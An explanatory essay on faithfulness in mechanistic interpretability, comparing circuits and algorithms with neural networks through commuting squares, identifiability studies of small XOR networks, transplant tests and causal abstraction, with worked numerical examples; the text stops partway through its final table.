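# Faithfulness between two explanations of a language model, and how to locate the gaps

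## What it means to compare two explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a neural network agrees with what the network computes. Researchers need the word because nobody designs that computation by hand. A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored numbers (the weights) and passes on a new list (the layer's activations). Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its developers can look up every weight and activation and still not know how the model gets from a question to its answer.

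Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a language model produces its behavior by studying what happens inside it. One researcher may offer a short algorithm as the explanation, another may point to a small set of units that seem to produce the behavior, and another may build a second network that is easier to read. A language model can also explain itself in words when asked. All of these explanations are much simpler than the network, so they all leave things out. Treating the network itself as an explanation too makes it easier to see what they leave out and whether it matters.

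### The network as an explanation

An explanation, in this broad sense, is a process that turns settings into predictions, together with the range of settings it should cover (its domain). Suppose someone drops a ball from the top of a building and it bounces instead of shattering. The setting consists of the height, the materials of the ball and the ground, and the ball's starting position and speed. The process might be Newton's equations without air resistance. These equations overestimate how hard the ball lands and wrongly predict that it shatters, so they fail to explain this drop. The same equations may work well for a drop of one metre, where the air hardly matters, so the definition has to include the domain.

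A neural network that replaced the equations and correctly predicted the bounce would be a more accurate explanation, but much harder to read. When the network itself is what we want to explain, the settings are its inputs, and its outputs are both the predictions and the outcomes to account for. Leaving aside rounding errors and hardware faults, a network is therefore a perfectly accurate explanation of its own behaviour over a stated set of inputs, but not a helpful one.

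Interpreting a network then means moving from one explanation to another. The *target* is the explanation that people want to understand, usually the full model. The *proxy* is the simpler explanation that stands in for it. The *mapping* specifies which parts, states and interventions of the target correspond to which of the proxy. A *gap* is any difference between what the target does and what the proxy predicts under the mapping.

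A made-up example shows what a mapping must contain. A language model reads a sentence about a film and outputs "yes" if the writer liked the film. A researcher proposes that the model counts negations and outputs "yes" when the count is even. "The film is good" has none and gets a yes, "the film is not good" has one and gets a no, and "it is not true that the film is not good" has two and gets a yes. The proxy is an algorithm with a single internal variable, which is either odd or even. So far, the proposal is only a guess about outputs. To compare the proxy with the model, the researcher must also specify where the variable is represented, say in fifty particular units in the twelfth layer, and which activation patterns in those units count as "odd" and which as "even".

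Researchers often explain a model's behaviour in two steps. They first pick out a *circuit*, a subset of the network's units and connections that they think produces the behaviour, and then describe the circuit as an algorithm. Each step has its own target, proxy and mapping, and either can introduce errors. An algorithm that matches the circuit exactly is still wrong about the full model wherever the circuit is.

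### What "faithful" has usually meant

The common definition of faithfulness predates most work on circuits. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a survey and opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

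An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon spot wrong answers better with this system than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases like this that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

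That leaves the question of what to test instead, and here the definition gives little help, since it does not fix what a model's reasoning is or when two pieces of reasoning are alike. Jacovi and Goldberg found that evaluation methods quietly relied on one or more of these assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
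- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

They presented these as the assumptions the field was in fact making, and left the question of whether they are sound for later. The assumption about two models matters most for comparing a target with a proxy, and taken literally it is false. For example, one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050, and they agree for every other upper limit too, but a description of the second program doesn't explain how the first one works.

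*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds its account on the distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* over some distribution of data to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own activations on that data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its internal computations, which gives the match a definite target. They call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique.

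This definition includes a domain (the distribution of data) and allows for degrees ("to the extent that"), both of which a usable notion of faithfulness needs. It is stricter about form, since it requires the stages of the explanation to line up with the layers of the model. That is natural for a circuit but awkward for the negation counter, whose single variable is either odd or even, while the model's twelfth layer holds a long list of numbers. "Closely match" has no meaning until someone specifies a mapping between the two, and a different mapping can change the verdict. Even if each network has only one ur-explanation, tests may not be able to identify it, because in some tiny networks several different circuits pass the same tests equally well, a difficulty known as non-identifiability.

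Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, but for a different reason. An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so they argue that it loses information and must diverge from the model on some inputs. A critic who keeps looking will find such an input, so a yes-or-no standard would make every method unfaithful. The argument does not seem to hold in every case, because a proxy can omit a network's redundant components and still match it on every input in a small domain. But the conclusion is hard to avoid for a language model facing open-ended text. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of the input space, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. They left open how to measure this. The field has still not settled its vocabulary. The position paper *Explainability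 Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* lists a clear definition of "explanation" first among the things researchers should provide.

### The commuting square

One way to measure faithfulness is to change something and see whether the target and proxy change together. An *intervention* sets some internal state of a network to a chosen value mid-run and lets the rest of the computation continue from there. An *ablation* is an intervention that removes a part by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input.

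The comparison can be drawn as a square, with the target along the top edge and the proxy along the bottom. Moving down means interpreting, which uses the mapping to turn a state of the target into a state of the proxy. Moving right means intervening and letting the computation finish. Two routes lead from the top left corner to the bottom right, one that intervenes first and one that interprets first. One example is the negation counter with the sentence "the film is not good".

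- *Interpret, then intervene.* Read the fifty units through the mapping, which gives "odd". In the proxy, change "odd" to "even" and run the algorithm to its end. It predicts "yes".
- *Intervene, then interpret.* In the model, overwrite the fifty units with the activations they have on a sentence with two negations. Let the remaining layers run, and read the output through the mapping.

If the model now outputs "yes" as well, the square commutes for this sentence and this intervention. If it still outputs "no", there is a gap. Over many sentences and interventions, we can measure the gap as the share of cases where the two routes disagree, so 34 disagreements in 200 cases give a gap of 17 per cent. We could also average the difference in probability, and the choice of measure matters. The theory of causal abstraction formally defines this kind of discrepancy as the error of a mapping.

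Commuting squares come from category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. Rios-Sialer (2025) applied that language to interpretability in *Category-Theoretic Wanderings into Interpretability*, an essay that mixes mathematics with personal writing. Among other topics, it discusses faithfulness in Anthropic's circuit-tracing experiments. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds a full framework on the same language. It pairs a mapping for how a model decomposes into parts with a mapping for how it behaves, and requires the two to commute, which ties any account of the parts to the observed behaviour. The framework measures faithfulness and complexity separately, so an explanation's brevity cannot offset its errors.

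The square can be a weak or a strict requirement, depending on which changes one tries. With no intervention, it only requires the target and proxy to give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, which is *observational faithfulness*. The proxy has *interventional faithfulness* when matched changes inside the target and proxy have matching effects on their outputs. A test for *counterfactual faithfulness* uses two runs of the model and moves the proposed component, or everything around it, from one run into the other. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies this test to a toy network, with a whole circuit as the component. It checks whether transplanting the circuit restores the original behaviour and whether corrupting it destroys that behaviour, then repeats both checks on the rest of the network.

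A circuit is part of the model, so the natural way to match interventions is to change the same unit in both. This match may still be wrong, because a unit may play a different role once its neighbours are removed. An algorithm shares no units with the model, so someone has to choose where in the model to look for each of its variables. If the square fails to commute, the problem may be the algorithm or that choice of location.

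### Three places where a gap can arise

A measured gap depends on more than the proxy. It helps to distinguish three sources.

A *mechanism gap* exists because the target and proxy compute by different steps. Suppose the film model checks only whether the word "not" appears, without counting how often. On "it is not true that the film is not good", the proxy predicts "yes" and the model outputs "no". Proxies trained to imitate a network can have the same problem. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one such proxy, the transcoder, which takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that the transcoder uses the same steps as the layer.

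An *evaluation gap* is a gap created or hidden by how the comparison is run. To check whether the fifty units are enough, the researcher ablates everything else in their layer. If she overwrites the other units with zeros, the later layers may receive activations unlike any they met in training, and the output may become nonsense. If she uses average activations, the model may behave as before. The two tests can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same units and sentences. The choice of score and pass mark can also reverse the verdict. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys these choices for circuits, where "faithfulness" usually means how well the circuit replicates the full model's performance. The paper's online summary identifies six ways ablation experiments often vary.

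An *observation gap* is one created or hidden by the choice of which inputs to test and which output quantity to measure. If every test sentence contains at most one negation, then "an odd number of negations" and "any negation" give identical predictions, and the test misses the mechanism gap in the film model. The output quantity matters because networks that answer yes or no usually produce a raw number, the logit *z*, and convert it to a probability by the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so that any logit above zero means "yes". Suppose the target's logit is 2.0 and the proxy's is 0.4. Both mean "yes", so anyone who records only answers finds no gap. But the probabilities are 0.88, a fairly confident yes, and 0.60, which is close to a coin toss. The top row below shows this case, and the other two show how loosely the three quantities are related.

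| Target logit | Proxy logit | Difference in logit | Difference in probability | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 | yes |
| 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | no |

The same difference in logits can mean a large or negligible difference in probability, and the pair with the closest logits is the only one that disagrees on the answer. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Experimenters often record only the most probable next token, and two models can agree on that token at every step while assigning very different probabilities to the other tokens. Any comparison loses some information, but the recorded quantity needs to keep the differences that the explanation makes a claim about. If the claim is only that the proxy gets the yes or no right, the difference between logits of 2.0 and 0.4 doesn't count as a gap.

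A researcher can locate a gap by varying the inputs, the proxy or the scoring while keeping the other two fixed. Suppose the negation counter agrees with the film model on 95 per cent of sentences with at most one negation. The researcher keeps the proxy and the scoring but tries sentences with two negations, and agreement falls to 10 per cent, revealing a gap that the original sentences did not show. She then keeps the new sentences and the scoring, and replaces the counter with the rule "any negation means no". Agreement rises to 94 per cent, so the gap is in the mechanism. If the new rule had done as badly as the counter, she could have kept the sentences and the rule and changed the scoring to see whether that was the problem.

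The procedure shows which choice a gap depends on, but not which choice was right. When zero ablation and mean ablation lead to opposite conclusions about a circuit, the disagreement comes from the evaluation, but picking between them takes a further argument about what the circuit was supposed to explain. In their summary, Miller and colleagues go as far as to say that the ablation determines the task. It is also harder to hold everything else fixed when varying the mechanism, because a new proxy usually needs a new mapping. For example, "any negation" is a different variable from "odd or even" and may be encoded in different units. A researcher who compares the two rules by intervention, and not just by their outputs, changes both the algorithm and where she looks for it.

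## A tiny network with several equally good circuits

A researcher who finds a working circuit in a large model can't tell how many others would work equally well, because there are too many candidates to check. In a network with half a dozen hidden neurons, a computer can check them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses this exhaustive search to test whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. The paper borrows the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions fix its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

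Two explanations can differ without being incompatible. One may describe single neurons and the other whole layers, or they may concern different behaviours. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible only if both explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but give different circuits or different interpretations of the same circuit.

### Counting every explanation

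Méloux and colleagues trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. In a multi-layer perceptron, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their main example is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and gives 1 if either check passes. We can't tell from the outputs which of these, if any, a trained network uses.

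The example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in total, so there are 262,144 ways to keep some connections and cut the rest. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations with two strategies, each corresponding to a way researchers in the field work.

*Where-then-what* first isolates each candidate circuit and computes its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers. For each circuit with zero error, the search then assigns every neuron a logic gate and a cut-off. Activations above the cut-off count as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation passes if the value read from each neuron's activation always matches the result of applying its gate to the values of the neurons that feed it. This is the same commuting square condition, checked without changing anything inside the network.

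*What-then-where* starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its variables. It tests each placement with interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. A placement passes if the algorithm predicts the resulting output for every pair of inputs.

Both strategies found many perfect explanations. The table gives the counts for the example network, for a second XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in more detail, and for the average network in their basic setup.

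| | Perfect circuits | Interpretations of those circuits | Algorithms that fit | Placements of those algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 85 | about 45,500 (536 per circuit) | 2 of 2 tried | 159 |
| Second network | 59 | 114,230 | 4 of 56 tried | 12 |
| Average, basic setup | 52.3 | 107,000 | 2.7 | 9.9 |

Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations rose to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, so the ambiguity does not depend on training.

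A later study of small Boolean networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined what affects how many equivalent circuits a network has. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more of them. Training methods that push a network towards fewer active parts correlated only weakly with uniqueness, and redundant circuits were more common on easier tasks. These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which have very wide layers but also do harder tasks.

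### Why the counts are partly inflated

The details suggest that not all 114,230 interpretations of the small network are rival theories. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network, and some of the differences between them matter much more than others.

Some of the differences between the interpretations are real disagreements about what a neuron represents. Half of the 24 interpretations treat one neuron in the first hidden layer as NAND, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. The other half treat it as NOR, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both work because the neuron has more than two activation levels. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. A cut-off of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the rest and gives NAND, while a cut-off of 0.321 separates the highest level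 and gives NOR. A more natural description is that the neuron counts how many inputs are 0, but the search allowed only two values per neuron, and part of the ambiguity comes from that restriction.

Other interpretations differ only on combinations of neuron values that the network never produces. For example, two of the 24 are identical except at the output neuron, which computes "not the first incoming value" in one and "the second incoming value but not the first" in the other. These gates disagree only when both incoming values are 0, which happens on none of XOR's four inputs. Forcing both values to 0 would distinguish them.

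The algorithms have a similar problem. Two of the four that fit the second network are "at least one and not both" and "neither both nor none". They occupy the same pairs of neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so many readers would call them one algorithm written in two ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about circuits. It tests the common assumption that structural differences between circuits are evidence of different mechanisms, and concludes that different circuits can share one mechanism.

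Some ambiguity remains even with a generous view of what counts as the same explanation. In the second network, "at least one input is 1" fits two different neurons equally well, and relabelling can't turn one into the other. The next step is to try a more demanding test.

### Two circuits that observation cannot separate

*Which Circuit is it?*, a series on the forum LessWrong by the user unruly abstractions, addresses this problem. It examines only which circuit best explains the full network, and leaves out the algorithms. The target is an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and the proxies are its subcircuits. Each neuron applies the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network outputs a logit, and a logit above zero means 1.

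A subcircuit is defined by the neurons it keeps and the connections it keeps between them. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these sets were not contained in one another. Most sets also had several perfect variants with different connections. Choosing the smallest circuit did not identify a single one, because some variants had the same number of connections in different places. The author therefore compared sets of neurons first, each with as many connections as possible, and left the variants for later. Two sets, numbered 34 and 44, ranked highest.

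The first comparisons used only outputs. On the four inputs, circuits 34 and 44 match the full network's answers exactly. Their logits differ from the network's, but four inputs are too few to conclude much from that, so the author added random noise to the inputs. Every subcircuit then sometimes disagreed with the network, and the scores for 34 and 44 stayed close to each other. Near the input (0, 0), circuit 44's logits seemed to follow the network's more closely, but circuit 34 matched the network's answers slightly more often.

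The author next tried inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), where the right answer is still 1. These did not separate the circuits either. The author concludes that outputs alone cannot settle the choice in principle, because there is always a wider range of inputs to test. That is true, but the two circuits are different functions with visibly different logits. They are tied only in that neither is clearly closer to the network on the scores the author tried, and a different score might have favoured one of them.

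The author then trained the network again with almost no noise. The new network still got the four inputs right, but its outputs elsewhere no longer looked much like XOR. The subcircuits now differed more from one another, and their ranking depended on the test. Circuit 44 held up better than circuit 47 under noise but did worse on distant inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network under noise.

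If the network gets an input wrong and the subcircuit gets it right, the subcircuit is unfaithful on that input, so outperforming the network is a failure for an explanation. Being closer to XOR is nearly the same as being closer to the network when the network has learned XOR well over a wide range, but not when it has learned only four points. The author draws a similar lesson, that tests on outputs are only as reliable as the full network is at the task, and calls it suggestive because it rests on a toy example. Retraining also changes the network being explained. Circuit 44 in the second network keeps the same positions as circuit 44 in the first, but its weights are different, so there is no reason to expect it to keep its rank.

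### Changing single neurons

To test interventional faithfulness, the author set a neuron to the same value in the full network and in the subcircuit and compared how the outputs changed. If the subcircuit leaves the neuron out, it predicts no change in the output. The neuron could be inside or outside the subcircuit, and its value could be normal (close to those it takes on the four inputs) or extreme, which gives four conditions.

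| Neuron changed | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | Circuit 34 follows the network slightly better than circuit 44 |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | Circuits 34 and 44 both pass easily |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every subcircuit fails |

We learn little from the extreme values, because their results depend more on arithmetic than on the circuits. Inside the circuit, the likely cause is that tanh saturates. It rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so tanh(0.5) is 0.46, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(5) is 0.9999. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer feeds one in the second with a weight of 1.5, and someone sets it to 10, so that it contributes 15. If the remaining connections add 2 in the full network and subtract 2 in the subcircuit, the totals are 17 and 13. The tanh of both is 1 to ten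 decimal places, so the test misses the difference it was meant to detect.

Outside the circuit, an extreme value has the opposite effect. Suppose an excluded neuron feeds the output with a weight of 0.3. Its activation normally lies between −1 and 1, so it can move the logit by at most 0.3 in either direction, and leaving it out does little harm. Setting it to 50 adds 15 to the logit, enough to change almost any answer. A subcircuit could pass this test only if the neurons it leaves out had almost no connection to the output. No input could make a tanh neuron reach 50, either. The test shows that the excluded neurons are connected to the output, which was already known.

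The author takes the result more seriously, as a sign that a circuit isn't fully isolated from the rest of the network. The author suggests, for example, that a hardware rounding error in a neuron outside a language model's refusal circuit might still affect refusals. That could happen, but the experiment gives it little support. A rounding error is tiny, so the values outside the circuit would stay much closer to normal, and circuits 34 and 44 both passed when those values were normal.

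Circuit 34 has the best average across the four conditions, but the average gives equal weight to tests that are not equally informative and makes the result look broader than it is. Circuit 34 did better only when the values inside the circuit were normal, and then by a small margin. Different weights would change the size of its lead but probably not which circuit leads, because the other conditions were close to ties. The author was not convinced by the gap either and went on to a third kind of test.

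### Transplanting the whole circuit

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, turns to counterfactual faithfulness. It moves activations between a *clean* run, whose output is the behaviour to explain, and a *corrupted* run on another input. With everything outside the circuit counted as its *environment*, this gives four scores:

- **Sufficiency.** Put the clean circuit into the corrupted run. The circuit scores well if the clean output returns.
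- **Necessity.** Put the corrupted circuit into the clean run. The circuit scores well if the clean output disappears.
- **Completeness.** Put the clean environment into the corrupted run. The circuit scores well if the clean output does *not* return, since otherwise the environment could produce the behaviour without it.
- **Independence.** Put the corrupted environment into the clean run. The circuit scores well if the clean output stays, since otherwise it depends on its surroundings.

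Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Circuit 34 alone scored highest on both completeness and independence.

Sufficiency and independence both describe a clean circuit in a corrupted environment, and necessity and completeness both describe the reverse. The scores within each pair probably still differ because ordinary activation patching holds the transplanted activations fixed while the network recomputes everything downstream of them. When the clean circuit is put into a corrupted run, excluded neurons further along receive clean values from it, so the environment becomes less corrupted and the test becomes easier.

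A made-up network shows how much this can matter. Its second hidden layer has two neurons, K and E, and the logit is the sum of their contributions. The circuit keeps the whole first layer and K but leaves out E. On the clean input, K and E each contribute +3, so the answer is 1. On the corrupted input, K contributes −2 and E contributes −4, so the answer is 0. The circuit by itself has logits of +3 and −2, so it gets both inputs right.

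| Score | From K | From E | Logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | +3 | +3 (recomputed) | +6 | Clean output returns: pass |
| Necessity | −2 | −4 (recomputed) | −6 | Clean output disappears: pass |
| Completeness | −2 | +3 (transplanted) | +1 | Clean output returns: fail |
| Independence | +3 | −4 (transplanted) | −1 | Clean output disappears: fail |

In this network, E does the same job as K, but more strongly. A circuit that omits E gives the right answers but describes less than half of what drives the output. The tests of sufficiency and necessity can't detect this, because E takes its input from the first layer and so changes along with the circuit. Only the tests that hold E fixed show what it contributes. Something similar may have happened with circuits 34 and 44, which would fit the author's remark that the causal effect of the environment made the main difference.

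After choosing the set of neurons, the author returned to the variants with different connections. The leading variants of circuit 34 all had the same scores, and some of them were not contained in one another. If the transplants work in the usual way, this tie was unavoidable, because a transplant specifies which neurons to overwrite in the full network, and all the variants keep the same neurons. The patched runs would then be identical for any choice of inputs.

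### How much the win for circuit 34 proves

The experiment shows that one test can distinguish between explanations that score equally on another, but it does not establish that circuit 34 is the right explanation.

The evidence comes from one toy network and the retrained version used for the tests on outputs. The transplants used only XOR's four inputs, which give eight ordered pairs with different outputs, so a difference in score could come from a few cases. Repeating the experiment on a few hundred networks with different random starting weights would take little compute, and would show whether completeness and independence usually identify a single best circuit or happened to do so here.

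There is also no independent way to check whether Circuit 34, which has the highest scores, is the "right" subcircuit. The known ground truth that the author attributes to the toy network covers only the correct outputs, which the researcher fixed by choosing the gate. Training found the steps that produce those outputs, so nobody knows independently which neurons belong to the right subcircuit, or whether any part smaller than the full network deserves that name. A network with hand-set weights would make a better test, because its designer would know which parts compute the gate.

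The author acknowledges that matching each neuron of the subcircuit with the same neuron in the full network is also an assumption. In the made-up network above, K determines the answer when it runs alone, but E can outweigh it in the full network, so calling it "K" in both cases hides its change of role.

The series was due to move next to *parameter space*, which means studying a network's weights instead of its activations. This is a sensible response to the tie among variants, since keeping or cutting a connection is a choice about a weight. By late March 2026 unruly abstractions had published four posts, and the promised fifth does not seem to have followed. Working separately, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method in May 2026 for splitting a language model's weights into simple subcomponents and studying how they interact to produce an output. Methods of this kind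 typically require the components to add up to the original weights, which is stricter than requiring the same behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave alike. Any set of weights can still be split into a sum in endlessly many ways, so the choice among them depends on further preferences, such as using few components and keeping each one simple.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

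Some would reply that it doesn't matter much if several circuits explain the network equally well. Pluralists in the philosophy of science hold that the world is too complex for a single complete description and that several explanations can coexist. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or help people change it. On this view, if 85 circuits all do that, it makes no difference which one we use.

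The reply is partly convincing. Engineers use different approximations of the same system every day, and few of them ask which is the true one. Non-identifiability may also reflect a fact about the network. If two neurons both carry a piece of information, an explanation that locates it in either neuron is correct unless it claims that the information is only there. Méloux and colleagues found that papers on circuits tend to refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour without ever stating that there is only one. Writing "a circuit" instead would be an easy way to fix part of the problem.

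The goals of prediction and control still favor some circuits over others. Explanations that predict equally well on the tested inputs can diverge on others. In the network trained without noise, the leading circuits agreed on the four standard inputs but behaved very differently elsewhere, so the choice between them determines what one expects on a new input. Control requires more than prediction. The circuit with K and without E predicts every output on the original inputs. Someone who trusts it would expect setting K to +3 to switch the answer to 1, but the answer remains 0 while E stays at −4. A pragmatist who wants control therefore has reason to care about completeness and independence.

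Some uses of a circuit also depend on ruling something out. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model which screens loan applications does not use the applicant's postcode. A circuit that reproduces the model's decisions without using the postcode shows only that the decisions could come about that way. Another circuit may reproduce them just as well and rely on the postcode, so the first circuit's accuracy does not show that the model makes its decisions without it.

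For those who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. The XOR series is a small example of the second approach. Adding tests reduced many candidate sets of neurons to one, but all the tests worked on activations, and the choice of connections remained unsettled. More tests of the same kind would probably not have settled it. It seems more useful to ask which differences between explanations matter for the purpose at hand, and then check that at least one test can detect them.

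### Which gaps the tests located

The output tests located an observation gap. On four inputs, the circuits looked identical to the network and to each other, but noisy or distant inputs revealed differences. The tests also revealed an evaluation gap, because which of circuits 34 and 44 looked closer to the network depended on whether the comparison used answers or logits.

Interventions with normal values inside the circuit gave weak evidence of a mechanism gap, somewhat larger for circuit 44 than for circuit 34. Extreme values mostly produced evaluation gaps. Saturation hid any differences inside the circuit, and impossible activations outside it caused failures that are poor evidence of how the network normally works.

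The transplants gave the best evidence of a mechanism gap. Low completeness or independence means that neurons outside the circuit contribute to the answer, and circuit 44 leaves out more of that contribution than circuit 34 does. The transplants could not locate any gap for the variants of circuit 34. These variants differ in their connections, so at least some of them must compute by different steps from the full network, but they all get the same score because the score is based only on neurons.

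## Matching an algorithm to a model's hidden states

The circuits of the XOR network consisted of some of the network's own neurons, so each neuron in a circuit had an obvious counterpart in the full network. An algorithm has no neurons, so the researcher has to supply the whole mapping between its variables and the network's hidden states. The theory of *causal abstraction* defines when such a mapping is exact, and its approximate versions measure how far a network falls short.

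### Two maps and a swap

In the theory, networks and algorithms are both *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. In a network, the variables are the activations. An intervention overrides one or more of the rules.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, connect a detailed model to a simpler one with two maps. The *state map*, τ, turns the network's activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The *intervention map*, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *I* that ω covers,

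τ(network after *I*) = algorithm after ω(*I*).

This is the commuting square written as an equation. It splits the mapping into where a variable sits and how to change it, which is useful because people can agree on the first and still disagree on the second. To set the film model to "even", one researcher might copy the fifty activations from a single sentence with two negations, while another might average them over a thousand such sentences. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which develops statistical guarantees for scores of this kind, counts the intervention map as part of the abstraction being tested.

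ω is undefined for most interventions on a network. For example, overwriting only half of the fifty units may produce a pattern that means neither "odd" nor "even", and then the algorithm makes no prediction. A common version of the theory assigns each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues prove that every mapping of this type can be built in three steps, which are dropping the neurons that belong to no group, merging each group into one variable, and then merging the values that the algorithm does not distinguish. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many other definitions are special cases of one general scheme.

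The standard way to test a mapping is the *interchange intervention*, which Méloux and colleagues used to locate algorithms in their small networks. It records a hidden state during a run on the *source* input and swaps it into a run on the *base* input. Because the network really produces the recorded state, this avoids the impossible activations that spoiled some of the XOR tests, though the swapped state may still appear alongside activations it has never occurred with before.

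A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate sum *S*, then adds the third. With the base input (1, 3, 5) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the swap changes *S* from 4 to 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14 after the same swap in the neuron that is hypothesized to hold *S*, that is some evidence for the hypothesis. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It can be low even for a network that gives the correct output on every ordinary input.

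The number of possible swaps grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes and output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes, there are 81 inputs but 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each of the algorithm's two internal variables. They could check all of these combinations, but researchers studying a language model can only check a sample.

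### An adder that leaks

In practice, an algorithm and a model's hidden states rarely match exactly, so we need a way to describe an approximate match. In this example, the proxy is the same algorithm as before, which computes *S* = *x* + *y* and outputs *S* + *z*. The target is a made-up network that adds the values of two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = *x* + *y* + 0.1*z* and *h*₂ = 0.9*z*. Both always output *x* + *y* + *z*, so comparing their outputs on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them.

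The obvious mapping matches *S* with *h*₁. The table shows the effect of copying the value of *S*, or of its counterpart, from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3).

| | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3.3 + 2.7 = 6 |
| Ordinary run on (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 9.6 + 5.4 = 15 |
| Run on (1, 2, 3) after the swap | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9.6 + 2.7 = 12.3 |

The target is off by 0.3 because *h*₁ also contains a tenth of *z*. In general, the error is a tenth of the difference between the two values of *z*. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the mean error is 0.33 and the largest is 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.5, 80 per cent of swaps match.

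The same mapping between the network and the algorithm therefore gets three different results, none of them wrong. "80 per cent" will probably sound worse to readers than "off by a third of a unit on average". The percentage also depends on the pass mark. The error is exactly 0.5 in a tenth of the swaps, so changing the rule from "up to 0.5" to "less than 0.5" lowers the score to 70 per cent. Requiring an exact match lowers it to 10 per cent.

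The choice of inputs also matters. With only the digits 0 to 4, the mean error falls to 0.16, the largest error is 0.4, and every swap passes at the original mark even though the leak is still there.

Theorists have turned each of these verdicts into a definition. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstractions*, propose a measure that takes the largest distance over all the interventions, which gives 0.9 for the adder. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice open. Their *approximate transformation* requires the researcher to specify a way of comparing the two sides, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. Applied to random digits, these choices give the three verdicts:

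| Comparison of outputs | Statistic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | Mean | 0.33 |
| Absolute difference | Maximum | 0.9 |
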